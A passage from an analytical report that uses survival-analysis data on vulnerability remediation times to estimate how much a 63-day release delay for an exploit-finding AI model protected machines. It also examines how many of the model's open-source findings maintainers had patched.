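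Survival analysis deals with this problem. Medical statisticians developed it for studies that end while some patients are still ill or still alive, and the same reasoning works for machines. A machine that is open at the last scan has an unknown repair time, but the analyst knows that the time is at least as long as the scans lasted. The standard technique, the Kaplan-Meier method, uses that partial knowledge by multiplying together a series of fractions, one for each day on which something closed:

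S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , for every closing day up to day t

S(t) is the estimated share of machines still open on day t. For each day on which at least one machine closed, n is the number of machines that were open and under observation just before, and d is the number that closed that day.

| Day | What happens | Open and under observation beforehand | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
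| 2 | One machine closes | 10 | 90% |
| 4 | One closes | 9 | 80% |
| 6 | One closes | 8 | 70% |
| 9 | One closes | 7 | 60% |
| 20 | Scanner loses the laptop | 6 | 60% |
| 30 | One closes | 5 | 48% |
| 45 | One closes | 4 | 36% |
| 60 | One closes | 3 | 24% |
| 90 | Study ends with two open | 2 | 24% |

The estimate first drops below half on day 30, so the median is 30 days, more than three times the figure from the repaired machines alone. The laptop counts as open for the 20 days when the scanner could detect it, and is then left out of the calculation. This assumes that machines the scanner no longer detects would have been fixed at the same pace as the others. The assumption can be wrong in either direction, because a forgotten laptop may never get the fix and a scrapped server no longer needs one.

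The company as a whole has no repair time because it never finished patching. If it had patched the last two machines on day 80, a study like Verizon's would have recorded 80 days. Verizon's 43-day figure likewise covers only the flaws that companies finished patching, about a quarter of the total. A median that included the unfinished ones could not be calculated yet, because companies had not finished patching well over half of the flaws.

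Some studies leave out vulnerabilities that are still open, which makes remediation look faster than it is. *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability*, from the scanning firm Tenable, excluded flaws that nobody had ever fixed, on the grounds that they could skew the results.

Qualys' report contains both kinds of figure for 2025. The main text puts the share of instances still open after 90 days at 11.9%, while the appendix written for the Verizon partnership gives 20.6% after 91 days. According to the appendix, its numbers may differ slightly from the main text because the two use different twelve-month periods, but that can hardly explain a nine-point gap. The main text describes its records as instances followed through to closure, and removing the 47 million unclosed instances from the appendix's data lowers the share open on day 91 to about 13%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come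 from leaving out unclosed instances. The higher figure is the one needed to estimate how many machines are exposed at a given time.

The starting day matters too, though less. Counting from CISA's listing instead of from detection raises Qualys' median for closed instances from 9 days to 13. Including open instances raises the median to about 18 days, interpolating between the day-7 and day-28 values in the table. Averages are higher still because a few very slow repairs pull them up. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a widely used toolkit for building Java programs, half of the repairs took 49 days or less, but the average was 266 days.

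### Older and slower results

Studies that look beyond the KEV catalog, or beyond the customers of scanning firms, find that organizations fix flaws much more slowly. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3* applied survival analysis to 2 billion flaws of all kinds at nearly 300 organizations. Half of the flaws were closed within 100 days, and a quarter were still open after a year. The typical organization, whatever its size, could fix only about one in ten of the flaws in its systems. Organizations that used exploit information to set priorities closed their high-risk flaws nearly twice as fast as the rest.

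The maker of the software made an even bigger difference. Organizations took 15 times as long to reach the halfway point with products from Oracle, HP and IBM as with Microsoft's, a gap Cyentia Institute attributes to automation and scheduled updates. A single median for "software" therefore combines products that organizations fix at very different speeds.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports the slowest repair times. Edwards works at Bitsight, a cyber-risk company that scans the whole internet from outside, so the data includes organizations that aren't its customers. The study covered 1.4 million organizations during 2023. Using the Kaplan-Meier method, it estimated a median time from detection to repair of 174 days for KEV flaws and 621 days for other flaws.

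Several features of the study's design help explain why 174 days is so much longer than the Qualys figures. Edwards counted how long an organization stayed visibly vulnerable to a flaw, so one forgotten server could extend the count. Outside scans mostly find servers that face the internet and almost never find the browsers and office programs on people's computers, which tend to get fixes fastest. Bitsight could test for only 195 of the flaws in the catalog.

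Some of those flaws were also very old. Heartbleed, a flaw from 2014, was still turning up in 2023. Owners who patched it promptly had done so long before, so a study that starts that late includes only owners who were slow to patch. Edwards checked whether late detection had distorted the results on meeting CISA's deadlines. It had some effect, but a much smaller one than a flaw's severity, its deadline or its use in ransomware attacks.

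| Study | What it times | Clock starts | Open cases | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualys, 2025 | One KEV flaw on one machine | Detection | Left out | 9 days |
| Qualys, 2025 | The same | CISA's listing | Left out | 13 days |
| Qualys, 2025 | The same | CISA's listing | Included | About 18 days |
| Verizon, 2025 | One KEV flaw across a company | Detection | Left out | 43 days |
| Edwards, 2023 | One KEV flaw at an organization, seen from outside | Detection | Included | 174 days |
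| Edwards, 2023 | Any other flaw, seen from outside | Detection | Included | 621 days |

Even in 2025, a poor year, owners of scanned machines had fixed 65% of KEV flaw instances by day 28. For these flaws, that disproves the claim on which the sceptical argument about release delays depends, that most machines are still unpatched when a delay of weeks ends. The argument is much stronger for internet-facing servers. Half the organizations in Bitsight's data were still exposed to a typical KEV flaw almost six months after detection, and to a typical ordinary flaw after more than a year and a half.

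### Whether KEV flaws are a fair yardstick

By Verizon's count, the KEV catalog held 1,526 flaws in February 2026. Qualys, counting on a slightly different day, found that the catalog included 0.48% of all the flaws ever entered in the public CVE register. The catalog grew by about 17 flaws a month in 2023.

That tiny fraction is not a random sample, because a listing is a signal to patch that flaw before others. Most of the flaws that a model like Mythos Preview finds carry no such signal. By late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, several times as many as the whole catalog lists. A typical owner would receive the fixes as ordinary updates, with no report of an attack.

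Organizations therefore probably fix ordinary flaws more slowly. But the overall gap, 174 days for KEV flaws and 621 for others, exaggerates the effect of being in the catalog, because nearly 60% of the KEV flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others. Among critical flaws alone, Edwards found that owners fixed the KEV ones 2.6 times as fast. The ratio was 1.8 among high-severity flaws, and there was almost no difference among medium ones.

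If the same ratios applied to machines inside companies, the halfway point for serious flaws that attackers had not yet used would move from about day 18 to between day 32 and day 47. That would still fall within a 63-day delay. This is only a rough estimate, because the ratios come from internet-facing servers.

Two considerations weaken the contrast. Attackers have a reason to favour products whose owners patch slowly, which would make fixes for KEV flaws slower than the flaws' urgency alone would suggest. And a program that updates itself installs the fix whether or not CISA has listed the flaw. Similarly, Edwards noticed that owners fixed old KEV flaws sooner than the lenient six-month deadline would suggest, probably because the fixes had been out for years and came with any regular update. For self-updating programs such as Firefox, a curve based on KEV flaws may even understate how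 quickly fixes are installed.

A flaw in the catalog isn't necessarily under attack now, either. Verizon found signs of attacks during the previous twelve months for 991 of the 1,526 flaws. Nearly half of those 991 were attacked almost constantly, on 96% of days on average. Only a fifth of the constantly attacked flaws had entered the CVE register in 2024 or 2025. The catalog thus mixes emergencies with flaws that attackers may have abandoned, so a sensible owner won't treat them all as equally urgent.

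The listing date is also a poor substitute for the date of the fix. A release delay helps when owners install fixes before it ends, so the natural starting point is the day the upstream fix came out. CISA often lists a flaw much later. In Edwards' data, flaws with deadlines of one to three weeks had typically been public for three to ten months before they entered the catalog. Where the fix came out well before the listing, the Qualys curve understates the patch gap.

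### Whose machines the data cover

The organizations in the Verizon and Qualys data pay for software that tells them which of their machines are vulnerable. Qualys's customers include a majority of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and a clinic with ten computers and no security staff is unlikely to be a customer.

Large customers dominate even within this group. The 527 million instances of 2025 came from a little over 10,000 organizations, an average of around 50,000 each, although the median organization in Verizon's data had only 16 distinct KEV flaws. An average that high is possible only if some organizations have many thousands of machines, and each machine counts equally in the curve. Edwards found that larger organizations repair KEV flaws faster, so a small hospital or water utility is probably slower than the Qualys curve. The curve also leaves out home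 computers, and those that update themselves may be faster.

Scanning firms also sell the remedy for the problem they measure. Qualys concludes that organizations need automated repair of the kind its products provide. Writing for the company in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) claims that no incremental investment in staff, tools or processes can close the gap. That claim is hard to reconcile with the table above. Between 2022 and 2024, owners cut the share of instances still open on day 28 from 45% to 27%, even though the number of instances more than quadrupled. One bad year after that is not enough to show that there is a permanent limit.

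Tenable, another supplier of data to Verizon, similarly recommends its own platform for managing KEV flaws. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly every product category, more than half of the affected machines were unrepaired. That percentage is far higher than any in the later part of the Qualys curve. Tenable also charts the average number of days that machines stayed unrepaired in each category, but it doesn't tie the percentage to a fixed time after detection, so it can't be compared with any one point on that curve. A commercial interest is a better reason to doubt such conclusions and the choice of headline number than to doubt the underlying counts.

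The records behind the 2025 curve stop at the end of October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. During the period they cover, owners had a few KEV flaws a month to fix and no particular reason to expect many more. The announcement may have made some owners install fixes faster. It also led to many more fixes, and in 2025 owners installed a smaller share of fixes on time when they had more to install.

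## Calculating what a delay buys from a remediation curve

In 2025, owners of scanned machines fixed about two thirds of KEV flaw instances within four weeks of CISA listing the flaw. Estimating the value of a 63-day delay from this remediation curve requires assumptions about attackers. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are rough.

Suppose a software maker publishes a fix on day 0, and an AI developer waits until day D to release a model that can exploit the flaw. Assume for now that no attacker can exploit the flaw before day D and that any attacker can afterwards. Let S(t) be the share of machines still vulnerable t days after the fix, and p the share that is never patched.

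### A formula for the curve

The simplest formula has owners patching at a constant rate r, so that the same fraction of the remaining patchable machines closes every day:

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × e^(−rt)

If 9% of machines never get the fix and the number of other open machines halves every 15.5 days, this becomes

S(t) = 0.09 + 0.91 × 2^(−t/15.5)

That matches the measured 35% on day 28 but fits badly on either side of it. Real owners are faster in the first week and much slower after the first month. Splitting the patchable machines into a fast group and a slow group solves most of the problem:

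S(t) = 0.09 + 0.61 × 2^(−t/7) + 0.30 × 2^(−t/65)

In this formula, 61% of machines belong to a group in which the number still vulnerable halves every week, and 30% to a group in which it halves every 65 days. The groups are a mathematical convenience, and nobody has identified them in the records. The table compares both formulas with Qualys's 2025 curve.

| Day | Measured | One speed | Two speeds |
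|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 68.1% | 75.5% | 67.3% |
| 28 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| 63 | No figure | 14.4% | 24.4% |
| 91 | 20.6% | 10.6% | 20.4% |
| 182 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| 364 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.6% |

The measured curve starts lower because it counts from CISA's listing, whereas the formulas count from the day of the fix.

When the delay ends on day 63, the one-speed formula leaves 14% of machines unpatched and the two-speed formula leaves 24%. Interpolating between the measured values for days 28 and 91 gives 26% or 27%, which is much closer to the two-speed result. The one-speed formula overstates the delay's benefit, so the rest of the example uses two speeds.

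### Removed and postponed exposure

One way to measure what the delay achieved is the share of machines still vulnerable on release day, S(D). With a 63-day delay, S(D) is 24%, so about three quarters of the machines are already fixed when attackers get the model.

The other measure counts time. Without the delay, every machine would have been exposed to attackers with the model from day 0 until its owner patched it. The delay takes away the part of that exposure that falls before day D, which is the area under the curve from day 0 to day D:

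A(D) = the sum of S(t) over every day from 0 to D

For the fitted curve and a 63-day delay, the area is about 25.6 days per machine, or 2,558 machine-days for every 100 machines.

Qualys calls the same kind of area Risk Mass. It estimates that the average organization accumulated about 33,000 machine-days of exposure to Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool. Around 12,000 came in the 30 days when attackers were using the flaw before it was public, 6,200 in the first 23 days after disclosure, and 14,600 later. If attackers had been unable to use Follina until 23 days after disclosure, the average organization would have avoided the first 18,200 machine-days, but 42% of its affected machines would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

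Machine-days avoided include both exposure that a delay removes and exposure that it only postpones. If an owner patches on day 20, a 63-day delay removes that machine's exposure, because the machine is patched before attackers have the model. If the owner patches after day 63, the machine may be exposed for less time in total, but attackers still get a chance at it. If the owner never patches, the delay only postpones the exposure.

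The next table divides the avoided machine-days in this way for 100 machines and a 63-day delay. The third row uses a slower curve from *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, by Lohn and Jackson (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper drew on an older study in which owners took about 100 days to install half of the fixes for a typical flaw.

| How owners patch | Still open on day 63 | Machine-days avoided | On machines fixed by day 63 | On machines still open |
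|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them on day 7 | 0 | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| Fitted 2025 KEV curve | 24 | 2,558 | 1,018 | 1,540 |
| Open machines halve every 100 days | 65 | 5,103 | 1,035 | 4,068 |
| Never | 100 | 6,300 | 0 | 6,300 |

When owners patch more slowly, a delay avoids more machine-days, but fewer machines are fixed by the time the model comes out. Owners on the 100-day curve avoid twice as many machine-days as owners on the KEV curve, but they have fixed only 35 machines at release, compared with 76. Measured by machine-days alone, a delay looks most valuable for machines that nobody will ever fix.

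The same thing happens over time on a single curve. On the fitted KEV curve, the first week of delay closes 33 machines out of 100, while the tenth closes about one. The tenth week still avoids around 167 machine-days of exposure, but nearly all of them are on machines that will still be open when the week ends, so extending a delay from nine weeks to ten mostly postpones exposure.

Postponement protects an owner who uses the extra week to take a machine off the network or block the attack in some other way. It is worth much less to an owner who does nothing with the week, and the area under the curve can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

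### When the fix comes late, or not at all

The calculation so far assumes that the fix exists from day 0. If it arrives on day 14 instead, matching the two-week average Anthropic gave, owners have only 49 days to install it before the release, and 27% of machines are still unpatched instead of 24%. (The one-speed formula gives 19% instead of 14%.) Losing two weeks makes little difference here because the fast group has almost finished patching by the release in either case.

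Flaws with no fix make a far bigger difference. By 22 May, 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had a fix, or 14%. Suppose each of the 530 affects the same number of machines, and count every pairing of a flaw with a machine as one possible way in. If the 75 fixes had all been available from day 0, the delay would have closed

0.14 × (1 − 0.24) = about 11%

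of the ways in by day 63. With fixes on day 14 the answer is about 10%. Roughly nine tenths would still have been open on release day, most of them because there was nothing to install.

In this calculation, doubling the delay to 126 days with the same 75 fixes raises the closed share from 11% to only 12%, while doubling the number of fixes raises it to 21%. In practice, most of the value of a longer delay would come from giving maintainers time to write more fixes. The count of 75 was taken 18 days before the general release, so it leaves out some later fixes.

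### Attackers who need time

Attackers need time to find each unpatched machine and decide whether it is worth attacking, so it is too pessimistic to assume that every one is compromised as soon as the model is released. Let m be the daily rate at which attackers reach any given unpatched machine, so that the average wait is 1/m days. Owners keep patching in the meantime, so whether a machine is compromised depends on whether an attacker reaches it before its owner patches it.

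The fraction in Commey's formula, one side's rate divided by the sum of both, also applies to this race, so the probability that attackers reach a patchable machine before its owner does is m/(m + r). *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fraction to work out whether attackers or defenders discover a flaw first.

With a single patching rate, the chance that attackers eventually compromise a machine is

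p + (1 − p) × e^(−rD) × m/(m + r)

The never-patched machines contribute p to the share compromised, because attackers eventually reach all of them. A patchable machine is compromised only if it is still unpatched on day D, which has probability e^(−rD), and attackers then reach it before its owner patches it. The delay D appears only in the patchable term, so a longer delay doesn't reduce p. If machines are patched at two speeds, the fast and slow groups each get their own term of the same form.

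| Average time for attackers to reach an open machine | Chance of compromise, no delay | With a 63-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 67% | 23% |
| 100 days | 29% | 16% |

The delay is more valuable when attackers are quick, because without it they would have caught many machines still unpatched in the first fortnight. With the delay, the fast-patching group is almost entirely safe whether attackers are quick or slow. The machines still exposed are the 9% that never get the fix and part of the slow-patching group. If the never-patched share is 4%, the low end of the estimate, fewer than half as many machines stay exposed permanently.

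The attack rate, m, also determines which of the two measures is more useful. When m is very large, the chance of compromise after a delay is S(D), the share of machines still open on release day. When attacks are rare, a machine's risk grows roughly in proportion to the time it spends exposed. The share still open is therefore more useful to someone worried about automated attacks on the whole internet, while machine-days are more useful to an owner whose machines attract few attackers.

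Delay slightly helps never-patched machines over a limited period. If attackers take 100 days on average to reach a machine, they reach 97% of never-patched machines within a year of the fix with no delay, and 95% with a 63-day delay.

#### Attackers before the release

The formula also assumes that attackers can do nothing until day D, although they already have older tools. Lohn and Jackson estimated how quickly people write exploits without advanced AI, using a public exploit archive and checking it against a private exploit developer's records. About half of the flaws had an exploit within 50 days. When they combined this with the time needed to write and install fixes, the share of systems both unpatched and exploitable peaked at 41% on day 55 and was still 8.5% after a year. Those percentages apply to the minority of flaws that are disclosed before a fix exists.

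Applying their exploit curve to the fitted KEV curve gives a rough correction. Attackers with ordinary tools would already have had a working exploit for about 9 of the 25.6 machine-days per machine within the 63 days, so the delay avoids only the other 16 or so. This estimate combines two unrelated data sets, and the exploit records date from 2018 or earlier. If attackers in 2026 can use models already on sale to turn a fix into an exploit faster than attackers did in those records, the delay avoids fewer machine-days. If they can do it within hours, the delay avoids almost none for flaws whose fixes are public.

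In Lohn and Jackson's model, using AI to write fixes faster does not cancel out what attackers gain from writing exploits faster, because owners are still slow to install the fixes. Their 2022 policy brief estimates that if software wrote both exploits and fixes instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than before.

#### A patching rate that falls under load

The patching rates may also fall when a model finds thousands of flaws at once. Cosandal and colleagues treat patching as a queue. If a team can install μ fixes a week and γ new ones arrive each week, the average time from joining the queue to installation is 1/(μ − γ) weeks. For a team that can install ten fixes a week, an increase in arrivals from eight to nine a week doubles the average time from half a week to a week. If ten or more arrive each week, the queue grows without limit.

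Real teams don't have to install fixes in order of arrival, as this queue assumes, so they can protect their most urgent work from the backlog. A delay that produces a great many fixes still slows their installation, and the effect could be large. If both groups on the fitted curve took twice as long, 33% of machines would still be vulnerable on day 63 instead of 24%.

The example keeps m constant, but Cosandal and colleagues also consider attackers who attract other attackers. In one version of their model, the expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they patch them. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay open unusually long push the average up without limit. On the fitted curve, an attacking population that doubled faster than every 65 days would grow faster than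 the slow group of owners patches. Such growth couldn't continue for long, but it suggests that a constant m understates the danger to the machines that stay open longest.

### What the example leaves out

Besides the 530 flaws it had reported to maintainers, Anthropic had another 827 confirmed flaws, also rated serious, that it had not yet reported. Including them lowers the share of flaws with a fix from 14% to under 6%, and the delay then closes about 4% of the ways in, instead of 11%. These lower figures still exclude thousands of candidate flaws that nobody had checked.

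Fixes by the Glasswing partners suggest that a delay can buy more. The 530 flaws are all in open-source projects, whereas the partners were repairing their own products, and some of those repairs take effect without customers installing anything. Cloudflare, which runs network services for other companies' websites, found 400 serious flaws in its own critical systems. When a company like that repairs its own servers, the patch gap is close to zero, and a delay of weeks can remove the exposure entirely.

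The model also gives every machine equal weight. If an attack on any of the 24 machines still open on day 63 would do three times as much damage as an attack on a closed one, those 24 account for 49% of the possible damage, so the delay has removed only about half of it. A better calculation would weight each machine by the damage an attack on it could do, but nobody has published a remediation curve weighted that way.

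The fitted curve starts when CISA lists a flaw and covers only KEV flaws, which owners fix sooner than others. Edwards found that serious flaws outside the KEV catalog take 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to fix. Stretching the curve by that much raises the share of machines still unfixed on release day (day 63) from 24% to between 32% and 38%, which is still a minority. The higher range is probably more realistic for the kind of flaws Mythos Preview finds, except in programs that update themselves.

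### A comparison with recorded attacks

The chances of compromise in the model depend on an invented attack rate. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) used real attacks instead. From more than 500 technical reports, they built a database of 86 advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled, patient attack groups, many linked to states. The database covers over 350 campaigns between 2008 and early 2020.

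They then tested update policies against that history. For five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader, they worked out which version a company would have had installed each month if it updated at once, or one, three or seven months after each release. They counted a campaign as a possible success if it attacked the version the company had installed at the time. The result is the chance of compromise given that attackers have already chosen to target the company.

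| When the company installs each new version | Campaigns that could have succeeded |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 22% to 58% |
| After one month | 58% to 64% |
| After three months | 72% to 75% |
| After seven months | 86% to 88% |

The ranges exist because most reports give only the month of an attack. The lower figure is based on the update coming first whenever both fell in the same month, and the higher figure is based on the attack coming first.

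Di Tizio and colleagues varied how long defenders took to update, whereas a release delay holds back attackers. The two are comparable only if attackers can't exploit the flaw without the withheld model. If so, a two-month delay lowers the chance of compromise by 11 to 14 percentage points for a company that updates after three months, because it is then as exposed as one that updates after one month. A company that already updates after one month would have every fix installed before the attacks began, which could lower its chance of compromise by as much as 36 points. For a company that takes seven months, the reduction is only about 6 or 7 points, assuming risk changes linearly between the published figures.

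The study's results fit the model, in which owners who patch within the delay can benefit the most and the slowest owners benefit the least. But even a company that updates immediately could be compromised by 22% of the campaigns in the study, largely because some attacks come before any fix exists, a danger the model leaves out. A head start could prevent some of those attacks too, if defenders find the flaws first.

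The percentages are less reliable than their order. They are based on roughly 70 campaigns, and the 95% confidence interval for a one-month lag is 52% to 74%. Di Tizio and colleagues also assumed that every campaign continued until 2020, which exaggerates the number of successes, and they call their probabilities an upper bound. Flash Player, one of the five programs, has since been retired.

They also found that a company that waited for a flaw to be published before installing the fix needed 44 updates over the twelve years, compared with 357 for a company that installed every new version a month late. Its chance of compromise was almost the same, at 61% to 67%. An owner overwhelmed by fixes could therefore skip most routine updates with little added risk, provided that somebody announces which ones close a flaw. Of the 75 fixes that Anthropic counted in May, 10 had no public advisory.

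## Whether fixes were written during the Mythos delay

Owners could not install fixes for most of the open-source flaws that Claude found, because nobody had written them by the time Fable 5 came out. On 22 May 2026, day 45 of the 63-day delay, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 6%. Companies repairing their own software probably did much better, but they have published hardly any counts of what they fixed.

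### The open-source figures, inside the delay and after it

Anthropic opened its public dashboard on 22 May and did not update it before the delay ended. The update of 2 November came 146 days after Fable 5's release. The table compares the May and November versions. Some of the May counts come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Garrity is a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities.

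| Stage | 22 May (inside the delay) | 2 November (after it) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched upstream | 97 | 629 |

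Anthropic sends some findings straight to maintainers without an outside review, often because the maintainers have asked for everything at once. "Acknowledged" means the maintainer has replied. Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once the maintainer has released a fix, with or without a reply. The count doesn't measure how many owners have installed the fix.

There is no published figure for 9 June, when Fable 5 came out and the delay ended. By early September the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which implies about three new fixes a day since 22 May. At that pace, maintainers would have patched roughly 150 flaws by 9 June, about a quarter of the November total. The last 50 or so would have protected few machines by then, because owners had had less than three weeks to install them.

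Some of those 150 fixes also predated the delay. Ghost released its fix in February, and the flaw that Claude found in nginx, a widely used web server, entered the CVE register on 24 March. In mid-April, VulnCheck found 40 entries in the register that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, including 28 for Firefox. Thirty of the 40 were published before the 7 April announcement. This earlier work counts toward the head start, which began in February, but not toward the 63-day delay.

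Fixes written after 9 June may still have been in time, because the head start lasts for as long as Fable 5's cyber safeguards hold and attackers have no equivalent model. The November figures are therefore some evidence of the head start's value, but very little evidence of what the delay added.

### Where the work stalled

Between 22 May and 2 November, Claude produced about 640 new candidate vulnerabilities a week. Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 150 a week, and maintainers released about 23 fixes a week, so the backlog grew at every stage.

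Human review was the main bottleneck at the start. Outside firms had checked 8% of the candidates by 22 May and 17% by November. Anthropic wrote in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it was still short of people to validate its findings. On 9 June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidates at the rate of the previous two months, assuming it reported all of them and Claude found no more.

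Anthropic had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. The difference of about 4,100 includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. It also considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more, and by May several maintainers had asked it to slow down.

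Maintainers knew about the flaws reported to them. By 22 May, they had replied to 91% of the reports and fixed 6% of the flaws. They prioritized the most severe, patching 75 of the 530 rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%).

The curl project shows how much work vulnerability reports can create for the people who receive them. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May, its maintainers spent hours checking five findings labelled as confirmed and accepted one, of low severity (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). In November, they received 45 more at once through OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched in October to send unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team judged five of the 45 to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another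 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it described.

Stenberg still considers the reports high in quality, since 41 of them identified a real problem, but they took a lot of work and improved security little. Many came with a suggested patch, and a few of those patches were almost exactly right. More often, someone had to read through an overlong report and write the fix by hand. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote. The project had also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few of the reports counted as one.

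OSS Scanner removes the queue at Anthropic by having maintainers do the checking. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

In March the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic and six other technology companies to help maintainers sort incoming vulnerability reports and fix the flaws, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. In August, after the delay, Anthropic added $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers. Claude can draft patches and sort reports, but maintainers still have to decide whether to accept the patches.

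### Two weeks per fix, and 14% fixed

In the same update that gave the 75 fixes, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average seems incompatible with a total of 75 fixes. If Anthropic had sent its 530 serious reports at an even pace over 60 days, the period Garrity used, and each fix had taken two weeks, maintainers would have patched about 400 flaws by 22 May.

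Anthropic said the number was low because it was early in the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The early timing explains only part of the gap. If fixes took two weeks on average, a 14% share fixed would mean the reports were about two days old on average. But by Garrity's count, at least 178 of the unpublished reports were about six weeks old or more.

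Later figures support the same conclusion. By November, every flaw reported before 22 May had passed its 90-day deadline. The dashboard listed 629 fixes, and some were certainly for later reports. Even if all of them had been for those first 1,596 reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since withdrawn or merged some of the reports and misses some unannounced fixes. It would still fall far short of the "many more patches" that Anthropic expected soon.

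The most likely explanation is that the average covers only finished fixes, like the repair medians that leave out machines that are still unpatched. A maintainer who receives ten reports, fixes one in 14 days and leaves nine waiting has an average fix time of 14 days but has fixed only 10% of the reports. Anthropic also didn't say when it starts counting. If it starts when the maintainer begins work, the average leaves out the time the report waited before that.

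A fix takes roughly two weeks once a maintainer gets to it. In November, though, about 4,460 reported flaws had no known fix, and at 23 fixes a week maintainers would need almost four years to clear them. They will never fix some of these because, as at curl, they don't consider them vulnerabilities.

Cornelißen suggests better checking would help. He runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws in open-source projects, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings because each one comes with a verified demonstration. His 15 projects received eight reports each on average, about the same as the 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard, so the volume from one sender doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. But Cornelißen is describing his own service, and his projects may have received fewer reports from other senders.

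### VulnCheck's audit

VulnCheck gives the harshest reading of the same data. Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its disclosure ledger in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and again two months later in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The ledger is a public list with a coded fingerprint for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check them against it.

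| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Marked withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Patched upstream, on the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck uses the ledger's count of fixes, which shows that maintainers have fixed 217 of 37,966 findings, about 0.6%, and only 15 since September. Both the numerator and the denominator are unfair to Anthropic. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no outside firm has checked and no maintainer has seen, and the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 in the two months when the ledger's rose by 15.

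Garrity could not reconcile the 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger with the 421 on its dashboard, and suspected that Anthropic had assembled the ledger with AI and reviewed it too little. Timing probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic hides the project's name and the details of a flaw until the disclosure period ends, and the entries marked as fixed seem to be the ones it has already revealed. But timing can't explain the whole gap, because with a wait of about 45 days after a fix, nearly all of the 421 should have been public by November. Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain it either. The ledger is therefore a poor measure of repair, and outsiders can't fully check the dashboard figure. VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442 CVE entries attributable to Anthropic by November, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which also suggests that the ledger undercounts.

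The jump in duplicates reflects flaws that Anthropic itself logged twice, which is how its glossary defines a duplicate. VulnCheck took the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic counts a finding that repeats an already known issue as withdrawn. Most of the duplicates seem to have come from the unreviewed reports. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 of those. In November, after removing duplicates, it counted 3,225, and its totals for reported and acknowledged flaws fell too. Perhaps a third of the unreviewed reports, then, repeated another report. That is less alarming than outsiders rediscovering the flaws, but it made extra work for the maintainers who had to read the reports.

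Other parts of the audit give better evidence of rediscovery. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The security company Aisle had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. An independent fix protects users just as well, but it isn't a benefit of the delay. These cases also show that people without Mythos Preview could find some of the same flaws, and attackers may be among them.

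#### How serious the flaws were

Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic attributes the difference to projects having their own severity rules, which Claude does not see. The outside firms agree with Claude much more closely. As of the November dashboard, they had assessed 1,430 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and they also rated 1,373 of them (96%) high or critical.

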